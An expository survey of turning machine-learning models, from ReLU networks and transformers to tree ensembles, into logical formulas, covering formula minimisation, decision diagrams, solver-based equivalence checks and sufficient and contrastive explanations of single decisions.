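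When the set of positive ReLUs is fixed, the network is a linear function. Each pattern of positive and zero outputs defines a region of the input space bounded by linear inequalities, and a direct conversion writes one term per region. N ReLUs have 2^N patterns, although many may be impossible. Ruling those out takes a solver that handles linear inequalities, because the simple rules that connect thresholds on a single input no longer cover every case.

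Depth can make the number of regions grow exponentially. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two ReLUs that together compute

2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

The layer's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Feeding it into an identical layer gives two peaks, and a third layer gives four. After ten layers, the network has 20 neurons, and its graph has 512 peaks made of 1,024 straight pieces. A single layer of 20 ReLUs could produce at most 21 pieces.

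If this network accepts when the final value is at least ½, it accepts 512 separate intervals of x. A term built from thresholds on x describes one interval, so a DNF needs at least 512 terms. Even a circuit needs at least 1,024 thresholds, one for each point where the answer changes. With 20 layers, it would need more than a million.

But the choice of features can remove this growth. Except at the end points of the intervals, x lies in an accepted interval exactly when its tenth and eleventh binary digits after the point differ. With binary digits as features, the ten-layer network therefore becomes a formula with 4 literals. This network is unusually regular, and for a trained network there may be no features that shorten the formula this much.

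### Transformers and temporal logic

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, read strings of tokens such as words or letters. If the string length is limited, the features can be statements such as "the third token is b", and the computation can be written as a circuit, as for any other model. Recent theorems instead concern a single formula that is correct for strings of every length.

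Such a formula needs a way to refer to positions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "at some earlier position" and "at the position just before" to AND, OR and NOT. For example, a string consists of repetitions of "ab" if it ends in b, every b comes just after an a, and every a except one at the start comes just after a b. Another operator, "since", means that one condition has held ever since another did. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) restates the known result that "since" alone can express everything the full set of operators can.

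All of the theorems simplify the transformer. In a real transformer, each position uses a step called attention to score other positions and average their contents, weighted by those scores. The theorems differ in how they treat the averaging and the rounding of numbers. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) distinguishes four levels of precision: a fixed number of bits, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, a number that grows polynomially with the length, and an unlimited number.

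**Attention to a single position.** *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each position copies information from only the highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or rightmost. It proves that every such transformer has an equivalent LTL formula of at most exponential size, whereas the best earlier translation was doubly exponential. Every number in the computation fits in polynomially many bits, so at most exponentially many values can occur. The translation lists these values in advance, and the formula only needs to express which position attention selects.

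Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that some of these transformers need a formula that large. Their construction starts from strings that contain a counter. With four bits, such a string has 16 blocks, numbered 0000 to 1111, with a marker after each. At every marker, attention finds the previous marker, and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. A small transformer can therefore accept only long strings. By stacking rows of such blocks and comparing each block with the one above it, they obtain a transformer of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is about 10^308 for n = 10.

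If an LTL formula accepts at least one string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the formula's size. A formula for this transformer must therefore be exponentially large in n. The gap is even wider for a finite automaton, a machine that reads the string once and has a fixed number of states. Its shortest accepted string cannot be longer than its number of states, so it needs at least about 2^(2^n) states. Conversely, every LTL formula can be converted into a transformer of polynomial size.

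These compact transformers are correspondingly hard to check. Deciding whether two of them are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

**Averaging with rounding everywhere.** *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that use ordinary averaging but round every number, including those inside attention, to a fixed number of bits. These transformers can count only up to a limit. They convert into exponentially large formulas in a weaker temporal logic that can refer to earlier positions but has no "since" operator.

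An example with counting shows why the formulas can be so long. In this logic, "at least three a's" has to be written as "there is an a, another before it, and another before that". A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can check for at least 2^p a's, which is 65,536 when p is 16. Yang and colleagues prove that if a formula in this logic accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the formula's size, even if the formula can reuse intermediate results. The formula for this transformer must therefore be exponentially large in p. In a logic with a counting operator, the same condition can be written as "the number of a's is at least 65,536". It is an open question whether every transformer of this kind has a polynomial-size translation into such a counting logic.

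*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends the translation to the transformer's numerical outputs. Each possible value of each output number gets a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the output has that value. The construction also uses a formula for every possible query, the list of numbers that a position uses to score other positions. A query of 64 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^1,024 possible values, so nobody could write this translation out for a transformer of practical size.

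**Averaging without rounding inside attention.** If only the numbers outside attention have a fixed number of bits, the transformer can compare counts of any size, for instance to check whether a string contains more a's than b's. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that these transformers with k layers match formulas of depth k in a counting temporal logic, where depth is the number of counts nested inside one another. The paper calls these transformers "fixed-precision", but Yang and colleagues would not count them as fully rounded, so results about "fixed-precision" transformers may describe different models.

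Formulas with counts can be short. A formula can check that brackets balance and are never more than four deep by stating that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. But Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in this logic, whether it accepts at least one string. Comparisons of counts can encode equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can tell in general whether such equations have a solution. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is therefore also impossible in general, even when the counts are nested only two deep.

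The exponential lower bounds come from hand-designed transformers that hold very large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers, and they leave open the corresponding size question for ordinary averaging.

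## Shrinking the expression and checking that it is equivalent

The conversions described so far can preserve a model's redundancy as well as its decisions. An expression may therefore be long because of the conversion procedure, the logical form or the function itself, and its length alone doesn't show which.

### Telling a poor procedure from a complicated function

Even small models that look different often compute the same function. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) listed all decision trees of depth at most 3 that score close to the best possible on a dataset. For COMPAS, which records new arrests within two years of release from prison, they found 12,785 trees on average but only 2,135 different functions. For Coupon, which records who accepts a coupon, 666 trees computed only 55 functions.

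A short equivalent expression proves that the function is simple. To prove that a function needs a long DNF, we can use the argument from the three-input neuron and search for a set of accepted inputs in which no two can share a term. Two inputs cannot share a term if the model rejects some input that satisfies all the literals on which they agree. If a procedure outputs 1,000 terms and the search finds 900 such inputs, the function needs at least 900 terms. If the search finds only 10, we still don't know whether the function needs a long DNF, because the smallest DNF may have more terms than the largest such set has inputs.

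Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, proved that the fully merged ordered decision diagram of a function is unique for a fixed order of features and smaller than any other diagram of the function with that order. Its size therefore depends only on the function and the order, not on the procedure that produced it.

### Finding the smallest DNF exactly

The classic exact method, which Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey developed in the 1950s, has two steps. The first generates every prime implicant, a term that guarantees acceptance but would not if any one of its literals were removed. The sufficient reasons for accepting an input are the prime implicants that the input satisfies. The second step chooses the smallest set of prime implicants that covers every accepted input.

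*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) gives a function of four features, A, B, C and D, that illustrates both steps. With values written in the order ABCD, the function accepts 0000, 0001, 0101, 0111, 1111, 1110, 1010 and 1000. A DNF with one term per accepted input has 32 literals.

As in the neuron's truth table, two inputs that differ in only one feature can merge into a shorter term. Each input in the list can merge with the next, and the last can merge with the first, which gives eight terms. No two of these terms can merge further, so all eight are prime implicants.

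| Prime implicant | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| not A and not B and not C | 0000, 0001 |
| not A and not C and D | 0001, 0101 |
| not A and B and D | 0101, 0111 |
| B and C and D | 0111, 1111 |
| A and B and C | 1111, 1110 |
| A and C and not D | 1110, 1010 |
| A and not B and not D | 1010, 1000 |
| not B and not C and not D | 1000, 0000 |

Each term accepts two inputs, so covering all eight takes at least four terms. The terms in every second row of the table cover all eight, starting from either the first row or the second. The function therefore has two smallest DNFs, which have 12 literals each and share no terms.

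Both steps soon require a lot of computation. Some functions have more prime implicants than possible inputs. An example is the function of 30 features that accepts an input when at least 10 features hold and at least 10 do not. Each prime implicant requires 10 particular features to hold and 10 others not to, so there are about 5.6 trillion prime implicants, compared with about a billion possible inputs.

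A single small decision tree can cause the same problem. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes. To guarantee the decision for the input on which every feature holds, a term must contain the last feature and one feature from each of r pairs, and there are 2^r ways to choose these. They ran the exact minimiser from SymPy, a Python library, on these trees. It took 40 seconds with 11 features and 46 minutes with 13. They stopped the run with 15 features after almost 42 hours. SymPy is slow, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev put the method's practical limit in general at a few tens of features, and the phoneme forest has 957.

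### Why no fast exact method is likely

Christopher Umans proved in 2001 that deciding whether a DNF has an equivalent DNF of at most a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem is therefore among the hardest in a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Even checking a proposed DNF is hard, unlike checking a solution to an NP problem, because it requires deciding whether two DNFs are equivalent.

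*Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) extends Umans's result to formulas with any amount of nesting. An AI model, GPT-Sol-6.1, found the proof, which settles a question open since at least 1979. The new proof needs only a single minimisation problem, whereas an earlier one needed repeated calls to a minimiser. It starts from another hard problem, deciding whether some k of n short DNFs together accept every input, given that all n do. It then builds a formula containing an OR of n literals that can shrink to k literals exactly when the answer is yes, so finding the shortest formula also solves the original problem.

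### What practical tools do instead

Practical tools look for a short expression without guaranteeing the shortest. Espresso, a minimiser that Robert Brayton and colleagues developed at IBM in 1982, repeatedly makes small changes to a DNF. Suppose it has reached this DNF for the four-feature function:

(not A and not B and not C) or (not A and B and D) or (B and C and D) or (A and C and not D) or (A and not B and not D)

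This has 15 literals, three more than necessary, but removing any single literal or term would change the function. Espresso can still shrink it by first making a term longer. The second term already accepts 0111, so "B and C and D" only has to accept 1111 and can become "A and B and C and D". Dropping D instead of A then gives "A and B and C", which also accepts 1110. This makes the fourth term redundant, and removing it leaves one of the two smallest DNFs. On larger functions, Espresso may stop before it reaches the smallest DNF, and its output doesn't show how much smaller the expression could be.

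Removing unnecessary literals from one term is fast if the model is a decision tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev took 1.7 seconds to do this for a path in a tree with 1,203 nodes, although the tree has at least 2^200 prime implicants.

Logic-synthesis tools, which engineers use to design chips, also shorten nested formulas and circuits. The thesis *Rectangle Replacement and Variable Ordering* describes a method that writes functions as tables and looks for rectangles in them, which correspond to common factors or shared subexpressions. For example, "(A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D)" combines each of A and B with each of C and D, so it factors into "(A or B) and (C or D)". This reduces the number of literals from 8 to 4.

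### The order of the features

For a decision diagram, a good order of features can save more than any other change. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have an overdue loan of any of n types. Feature a1 means that the applicant has a loan of type 1, and b1 means that payments on loans of type 1 are late. The function is

(a1 and b1) or (a2 and b2) or ... or (an and bn)

If the diagram tests the features in the order a1, b1, a2, b2 and so on, it needs only two nodes per pair, because after each pair either the answer is known or the earlier features no longer matter. If it tests all the a's first, it needs a separate path for each combination of their values, because each b matters only if its own a holds. This takes 2^n − 1 nodes for the a's and another 2^n − 1 for the b's.

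| Pairs | Literals in the DNF | Nodes, pairs together | Nodes, all a's first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

Finding the best order is a hard problem, but Bryant found that people who understand the features can usually choose an adequate one. A common heuristic is to list the features in the order they appear in the expression, from left to right, which gives the good order here. The order doesn't affect the diagram's size if the answer depends only on how many features hold, as in a majority vote. The size is then at most proportional to n².

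Other functions need a large diagram in every order. Bryant proved this for multiplying whole numbers. His slides, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, give 40,563,945 nodes for multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and each additional bit multiplies the size by 2.86.

### Using impossible inputs

A minimiser can use fewer literals if some combinations of features never occur. In the four-feature function, let A mean "age is below 30" and B mean "age is above 60". No applicant satisfies both, so the expression can either accept or reject each of the four inputs that begin with 11.

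In the exact method, the first step treats these inputs as accepted, which allows more merging, and the second step doesn't have to cover them. "A and not B and not D" shrinks to "A and not D", because the only additional inputs it accepts are impossible. Similarly, "not A and B and D" shrinks to "B and D". The result is

(A and not D) or (B and D) or (not A and not B and not C)

with 7 literals instead of 12.

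The new expression is equivalent to the original only on the 12 possible inputs. It accepts 1100 and 1101, which the original rejects. If we ignore the rule about age, the number of accepted inputs therefore rises from 8 to 10, although only 6 of those 10 are possible.

The rule about age follows from the meaning of the features, which makes it safer to use than a pattern in the training data. If no one under 30 in that data owns a house, a minimiser could treat homeowners under 30 as impossible, and the expression might then disagree with the model when one applies.

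### Moving between forms

An expression that is short in one form can be very long in another. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, converted artificial naive Bayes classifiers into ordered diagrams, and the diagrams into CNFs. Their procedure writes one group of literals for each path that ends in "reject". If the model rejects when A holds and B does not, the group is "not A or B", which excludes exactly the inputs on that path. The table gives the average sizes.

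| Features | Nodes in the diagram | Groups in the CNF |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 42 | 64 |
| 16 | 370 | 2,598 |
| 20 | 1,020 | 27,122 |
| 22 | 2,546 | 123,878 |
| 25 | 8,626 | 684,847 |

Many paths can run through the same node, and the CNF lists each path separately, so it loses the reduction in size from merging. With 25 features, the CNF has about 79 groups per node. The second conversion took 91 hours on average. Boumazouza and colleagues did not minimise the CNFs, so shorter ones may exist, though minimisation cannot help for some functions, such as parity.

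With one auxiliary variable per node, four groups per node are enough, which is about 34,500 groups for the largest diagrams in the table. Boumazouza and colleagues avoided auxiliary variables because they wanted explanations that use only the classifier's own features.

### Checking equivalence with a solver

Minimisers can contain bugs, and a rule about impossible inputs can be wrong, so the final expression should be checked against the original model. The standard check is the one that Shih used while building diagrams for neural networks. It gives a SAT solver an encoding of the model with output m and an encoding of the expression with output e, both reading the same features. It then adds the condition that the outputs differ:

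(m or e) and (not m or not e)

Any solution contains an input on which the model and the expression disagree, and if there is no solution, the two are equivalent. The check must include the rules about impossible inputs, because without them the solver could report 1100 as an error in the 7-literal expression above.

The same approach works for tree ensembles with numeric inputs if the solver can also handle arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) turns each path into a statement that if all the path's conditions hold, the tree outputs the leaf's value. The solver then either finds an input that violates a required property or proves that none exists. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) reduces the work by discarding combinations of paths that no input can follow.

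Checking whether two decision trees are equivalent doesn't require a solver. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compare each path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different class. If the conditions on two such paths are compatible, the trees disagree on any input that satisfies both. If no two such paths are compatible, the trees are equivalent. Comparing two trees of 1,203 nodes took 3.7 seconds, and two of 6,003 nodes took about eight minutes.

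Comparing two minimised DNFs term by term is an unreliable check of equivalence, because a function can have several smallest DNFs. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raise this objection to the method of McTavish and colleagues, which is correct only if the minimiser always breaks ties the same way. Comparing the complete lists of prime implicants is reliable, because each function has only one, but the lists can be exponentially long.

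For forests, networks and large voting models, the solver may run out of time. The result is then unknown, because failing to find a disagreement doesn't prove equivalence.

### What sampling can miss

Running the model and the expression on many inputs takes less computation than using a solver, but it can miss rare disagreements. Suppose an expression over 30 features lacks one term with 20 literals, and no other term accepts the same inputs. The expression is then wrong on 1,024 inputs, about one in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing all of them. If such a test finds no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the two differ on less than about 0.03% of inputs, but that could still be more than 300,000 inputs.

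Test data have a different weakness, because they cover only cases like those already collected. Przybysz and colleagues compared two Tsetlin machines trained with the same settings on film reviews. Both had a test accuracy of 82.53%, and they disagreed on only one of 100 test reviews. A solver then searched for disagreements that appear when up to three words are added to or removed from a review. It finished within the time limit on 60 reviews and found a disagreement for 20 of them. These 60 may not be typical, since they were the easiest to search.

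Sampling is still useful alongside a solver because the solver checks an encoding of the model, not the program that makes the decisions. If the encoding handles ties or rounding differently, the solver's result may not hold for the program. Running the program on random inputs, and on every input where the solver reports a disagreement, can reveal such errors.

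## Explaining one decision instead of the whole model

If an expression is still too long after minimisation, one alternative is to explain decisions one at a time. A sufficient reason contains at most one literal per feature, however long the DNF of the whole model is. A majority vote over 21 features needs a DNF of 352,716 terms, but any 11 yes votes are enough to explain an acceptance. A solver can find a reason directly from the model, without writing out the DNF first. However, the solver takes time, the same decision can have a large number of different reasons, and a reason does not cover every input.

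### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* uses a toy forest that predicts heart disease from four features: blocked arteries (A), good circulation (G), chest pain (P) and weight over 75 (W).

- Tree 1 votes yes if A and P hold.
- Tree 2 votes yes if W holds and G does not.
- Tree 3 votes yes if G and A hold, or if P holds and G does not.

The majority vote is equivalent to

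P and (A or (not G and W))

Suppose a patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes. The only sufficient reason is "A and P", because blocked arteries and chest pain together guarantee a yes whatever the circulation and weight, and neither does so alone.

A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed and all the others stayed the same. For this patient, A alone is a contrastive reason, and so is P alone.

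If the same patient weighed 80, the decision would have two sufficient reasons, "A and P" and "P and not G and W", and three contrastive reasons: P alone, A together with G, and A together with W. Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason, because otherwise changing the contrastive features would reverse a decision that the sufficient reason guarantees.

When a feature has more than two values, a contrastive reason does not specify which new values would reverse the decision. Ji and Darwiche give the example of Susan, who is over 55, is overweight and has blood type A. Their toy medical classifier outputs yes for her, and her weight and blood type together are a contrastive reason. Changing them to normal weight and type O reverses the decision, but changing them to underweight and type AB does not.

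### Finding a reason by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with all of the input's feature values, which together guarantee the decision, and frees one feature at a time. After each step, a solver searches for an input that agrees with the values still fixed but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. The table shows the steps for the patient who weighs 80.

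| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Input with a different decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not G, P, W | none | A stays free |
| G | P, W | open arteries, good circulation | G fixed again |
| P | not G, W | no chest pain | P fixed again |
| W | not G, P | open arteries, weight 75 or less | W fixed again |

The result is "P and not G and W". One pass is enough, because a feature needed for the guarantee at an earlier step is still needed when fewer values are fixed. The algorithm therefore makes one solver call per feature.

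Testing the features in reverse order gives the shorter reason "A and P". Deletion therefore finds a reason that cannot lose any of its features, but not necessarily the shortest one. To find a contrastive reason, the algorithm starts with every feature free and fixes each one in turn if the decision could still change afterward.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, use the link between sufficient and contrastive reasons to find a shortest sufficient reason. For the patient who weighs 80, the search begins with the empty set, which does not guarantee the decision. The solver's counterexample leads to the contrastive reason P. The smallest set that shares a feature with this reason is P itself, which also fails and leads to a second contrastive reason, the set of A and G. The set of A and P shares a feature with both contrastive reasons and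 passes the test. No single feature could have passed, because it would miss at least one of the two contrastive reasons.

### Keeping the solver's encoding small

A SAT solver takes the forest as a CNF. As with Tsetlin machines, auxiliary variables keep the CNF short, because it can then count votes instead of listing combinations of trees. The variable v1 means "tree 1 votes yes", and each path becomes one group. The path where A and P hold becomes "not A or not P or v1". With more than two classes, extra variables let the solver choose which rival class to compare with the winner, so two vote-counting constraints are enough for any number of classes.

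With auxiliary variables, the CNF is no longer equivalent to the forest, but that does not matter here, because the solver only has to determine whether an input with a different decision exists. If it finds a solution, the feature values describe that input, and the auxiliary values can be ignored.

Boosted trees add scores, which are harder to express in CNF than votes. Izza and colleagues therefore use a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the solution with the highest total weight. It maximises the rival class's score minus the winning class's score over all inputs that agree with the fixed values. If the maximum is negative, the decision cannot change, so the solver can stop as soon as it has determined the sign.

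One example is a six-tree model that classifies iris flowers, applied to a flower with a petal length of 1.4. Both trees for the species setosa test only petal length, so setosa's score stays at 0.723 if that value is fixed. Versicolor can reach at most 0.641 and virginica stays at −0.416, whatever the other measurements are. Petal length alone is therefore a sufficient reason for the model to predict setosa. The same holds for any flower with a petal length below 2.45, the lowest threshold on that input.

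### How hard the solver's question is

The encoding is small, but the question it expresses can still be hard to answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares five questions about one decision, for single models and for ensembles that combine models by a plain or weighted vote.

| Question | One decision tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
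|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most d features reverse it? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these values fixed, what share of inputs keeps the decision? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
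| What is a feature's Shapley value? | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

An NP-complete problem is to decide whether something exists, a coNP-complete problem is to decide whether nothing does, and a #P-complete problem is to count how many there are. None of these problems has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete entries are as hard as minimising a DNF. Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the features by averaging how much each feature adds to those already known.

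For neural networks, explaining a single model is already as hard as explaining an ensemble, because an ensemble of networks is itself a network.

**Using smaller models in an ensemble** does not make the ensemble easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard even if no model exceeds a fixed size. For trees, this is because satisfying a CNF is already hard when every group has three literals, and converting the CNF into a forest turns each such group into a tree with only three tests.

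Using fewer trees does help. With k trees of m leaves each, an algorithm can check all m^k ways to choose one leaf per tree, to see which are possible and how the trees vote in each. For a fixed number of trees, this takes polynomial time and answers every question in the table except finding the shortest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Three trees with 533 leaves each have about 150 million combinations, while a hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about 10^120, although the total number of leaves is about the same. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter.

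Two linear models can be hard to explain together, even though each is easy to explain alone. Suppose one model accepts an input if the weights of its features add up to at least some target, and the other accepts if they add up to at most that target. A vote that requires both models to accept will accept only inputs whose weights add up to exactly the target. Deciding whether any such input exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. For the shortest sufficient reason, the proof uses five linear models. But subset-sum is only hard when the numbers have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a decision diagram could keep track of both sums.

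### What solvers manage in practice

These results describe worst cases, and trained forests are often much easier. Izza and colleagues report results for forests of 100 trees on 31 datasets, with depths of 3 to 6 and 920 to 12,004 nodes per forest. They ran the solver on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The results for sufficient reasons date from 2021, and those for contrastive reasons are new.

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Forest nodes | Groups in the CNF | Inputs in a sufficient reason | Time | Inputs in a contrastive reason |
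|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 3 | 1,446 | 25,603 | 2.0 | 0.03 s | 1.3 |
| phoneme | 5 | 2 | 8,962 | 49,840 | 3.0 | 0.09 s | 1.7 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 12,004 | 59,922 | 9.9 | 0.94 s | 1.9 |
| twonorm | 20 | 2 | 6,266 | 46,901 | 12.0 | 0.10 s | 3.2 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 2,614 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 s | 7.0 |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 s | 10.6 |

Computing a sufficient reason takes less than one second on average for all but two of the 31 datasets. The average is a tenth of a second for twonorm, even though the diagram of a much smaller forest had more than 9 million nodes on that dataset. The number of classes seems to affect the time more than the number of nodes does.

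A decision that takes little computation can still have a long reason. For sonar, a typical reason includes 36 of the 60 measurements, which can take as many as 72 literals when written with thresholds. Contrastive reasons are much shorter. In majority-vote forests, they average 3 inputs, and searching for the smallest ones reduces the average to 1.8 but takes about five times as long.

For boosted trees with 50 trees per class, the MaxSAT method took 3.2 seconds per sufficient reason on average and 42 seconds at worst. An earlier method, which uses a solver that can handle arithmetic, took 17 seconds on average and up to 25 minutes.

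Izza and colleagues recommend their method for trees of depth up to 6. They expect the encoding to become unmanageable at a depth of 8 to 10 because it grows exponentially with depth. The limit seems to depend on the model, since *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* includes a forest of depth 8, with 44,304 nodes and 26 classes, for which the solver needed 1.6 seconds per reason on average and at most 7.

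The guarantee also depends on the software being correct. Izza and colleagues left a rival toolkit, PyXAI, out of their comparison because four of the five had earlier found wrong and redundant reasons when testing its output. Users can check a reason themselves with one solver call to test whether it guarantees the decision and one more per feature to test whether that feature is redundant.

### Reasons that need no solver

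In a single decision tree, the tests on an input's path guarantee the decision, but some may be redundant. For example, a tree might check for 20 warning signs one after another and accept as soon as it finds one. An input with only the last sign goes through all 20 tests, although that sign alone is a sufficient reason for the decision. According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, a path can contain arbitrarily many redundant features. Deleting them is fast and needs no solver.

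The same work extends this idea to forests with what it calls majoritary reasons. A majoritary reason is a minimal set of an input's feature values for which more than half of the trees are certain to vote for the decision. The deletion algorithm can check each tree separately, so it needs no solver and takes time at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest.

Majoritary reasons can include unnecessary features. For example, one three-tree forest recognises *Cattleya* orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and a sympodial growth form. For a plant with all four, fragrance and growth form are a sufficient reason, but every majoritary reason has three features. Fixing only fragrance and growth form guarantees that at least two trees vote yes, but which two depends on the other features.

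In theory, majoritary reasons can be arbitrarily longer than sufficient ones, but in experiments on 15 datasets they were usually slightly shorter. The comparison favours them, however, because each majoritary reason was the shortest result of running deletion with 50 random feature orders, while each sufficient reason was computed only once.

With a limit of ten minutes per decision, the solver found the shortest sufficient reasons for only 10 of 3,750 decisions. An incomplete search for the shortest majoritary reason was more useful. On a forest of 85 trees that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s using 5,000 features, it found reasons considerably shorter than the sufficient ones within ten seconds.

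### Hundreds of reasons for one decision

A solver may find one reason quickly even if hundreds of others are equally valid. Ji and Darwiche listed all the sufficient and contrastive reasons for up to 100 test cases per dataset. The table gives averages per decision, and the times exclude building the restricted circuits that the method requires.

| Dataset | Inputs | Trees | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons | Time to list the sufficient reasons |
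|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 761 | 778 | 77 s |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 132 | 237 | 7.4 s |
| twonorm | 20 | 10 | 122 | 125 | 3.1 s |
| segment | 19 | 12 | 29 | 39 | 0.3 s |
| phoneme | 5 | 64 | 2.9 | 3.3 | under 0.001 s |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.6 | under 0.001 s |

A small model can still have many reasons per decision, as the ionosphere forest does with only 270 nodes, a quarter as many as the iris forest. More features allow more combinations. The number of reasons also depends on the margin of the vote. In a majority vote over 21 features, an input with exactly 11 yeses has one sufficient reason, while an input with 21 yeses has 352,716, one for each term of the DNF.

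Someone who sees only one of 761 reasons cannot conclude that the features missing from it played no role in the decision. If a loan refusal has one sufficient reason that includes the applicant's age and another that does not, the lender can report just the second and still be telling the truth.

One remedy is to combine all the reasons for a decision into one nested expression, which Ji and Darwiche call the complete reason. For Susan, it is "age is 55 or over, and blood type is A or weight is over", which covers both of her sufficient reasons and mentions age only once. Computing it takes time proportional to the size of the restricted circuit, which has about 580,000 nodes per class for ionosphere.

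Another remedy is to report only the smallest changes that would reverse the decision. On all 19 datasets, reversing a decision required changing fewer than two features on average. On 17 of them, describing all the smallest changes took fewer than ten conditions on average.

### Inputs that a reason does not match

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision for every input that matches it but implies nothing about the others. In the majority vote over 21 features, a reason fixes 11 features and leaves 10 free, so it covers 1,024 of the 1,048,576 inputs the model accepts. Joining enough reasons with OR would cover all the accepted inputs, but the result would be the full DNF again.

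A solver can instead check a single property across all inputs without producing an expression to read. Izza and colleagues check whether two people who differ only in protected features, such as race or gender, can receive different decisions. They encode two copies of the forest and require their outputs to differ. For four forests of 100 trees, the check took less than half a second each. It proved that a credit model never gives two such people different decisions, and it found violations in the other three forests. One of these, trained on promotion decisions for firefighters, had a test accuracy of 100%.

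### Reasons that hold with high probability

A reason can be shorter if it only has to preserve the decision for most of the matching inputs. Suppose all 21 features in the majority vote are yes. An exact reason needs 11 of them. If only seven are fixed, the vote still accepts 15,914 of the 16,384 matching inputs, or 97%. If nine are fixed, it accepts 99.7%.

The fourth question in the table by Bassan and colleagues is how large this share is. Computing it is easy for one decision tree but #P-complete for tree ensembles and even for a single linear model. If the linear model's weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm that keeps a running sum can compute the share efficiently.

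The deletion algorithm also becomes less reliable, because fixing another feature can lower a probability even though it can never break an exact guarantee. In the heart disease forest, fixing only chest pain for the patient who weighs 70 gives a yes for five of the eight matching inputs, or 62.5%. Fixing the weight as well gives a yes for two of four, or 50%. Deletion can therefore stop at a set from which it cannot remove any single feature, even though a much smaller set would meet the required probability.

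These percentages treat all combinations of the free features as equally likely. Patients with chest pain may have blocked arteries far more than half the time, so a reason that holds for 97% of all matching inputs could hold for a larger or smaller share of matching patients.

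## Accepting errors for a shorter formula

A reason for one decision gets shorter if it may fail on a few of the inputs it matches, and allowing errors can also shorten an expression for the whole model. A surrogate, for example, is a small tree or rule list that imitates a larger model without being equivalent to it. Even with errors allowed, the expression can still be too large. For a majority vote over 101 features, allowing errors on 9% of inputs cuts the number of terms in a DNF by a factor of more than 10^17, but hundreds of billions of terms remain.

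### Fitting a stand-in to a model's answers

To fit a stand-in, someone runs the model on a set of inputs and trains a small tree or rule list on the model's answers instead of the true labels. The heart disease forest from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand. It predicts disease when

P and (A or (not G and W))

holds, where P is chest pain, A is blocked arteries, G is good circulation and W is a weight over 75. This covers 5 of the 16 possible inputs.

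Suppose the training set contains each of the 16 inputs once. A tree learner first picks the test that best separates the yes answers from the no answers, which here is P. The forest rejects all eight inputs without chest pain and accepts five of the eight with it. Among the eight inputs with chest pain, the best next test is A, because the forest accepts all four with blocked arteries but only one of the four without. If the learner stops there, the stand-in is "P and A".

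| Stand-in | Literals | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| always no | 0 | 5 of 16 | 69% |
| P | 1 | 3 of 16 | 81% |
| P and A | 2 | 1 of 16 | 94% |
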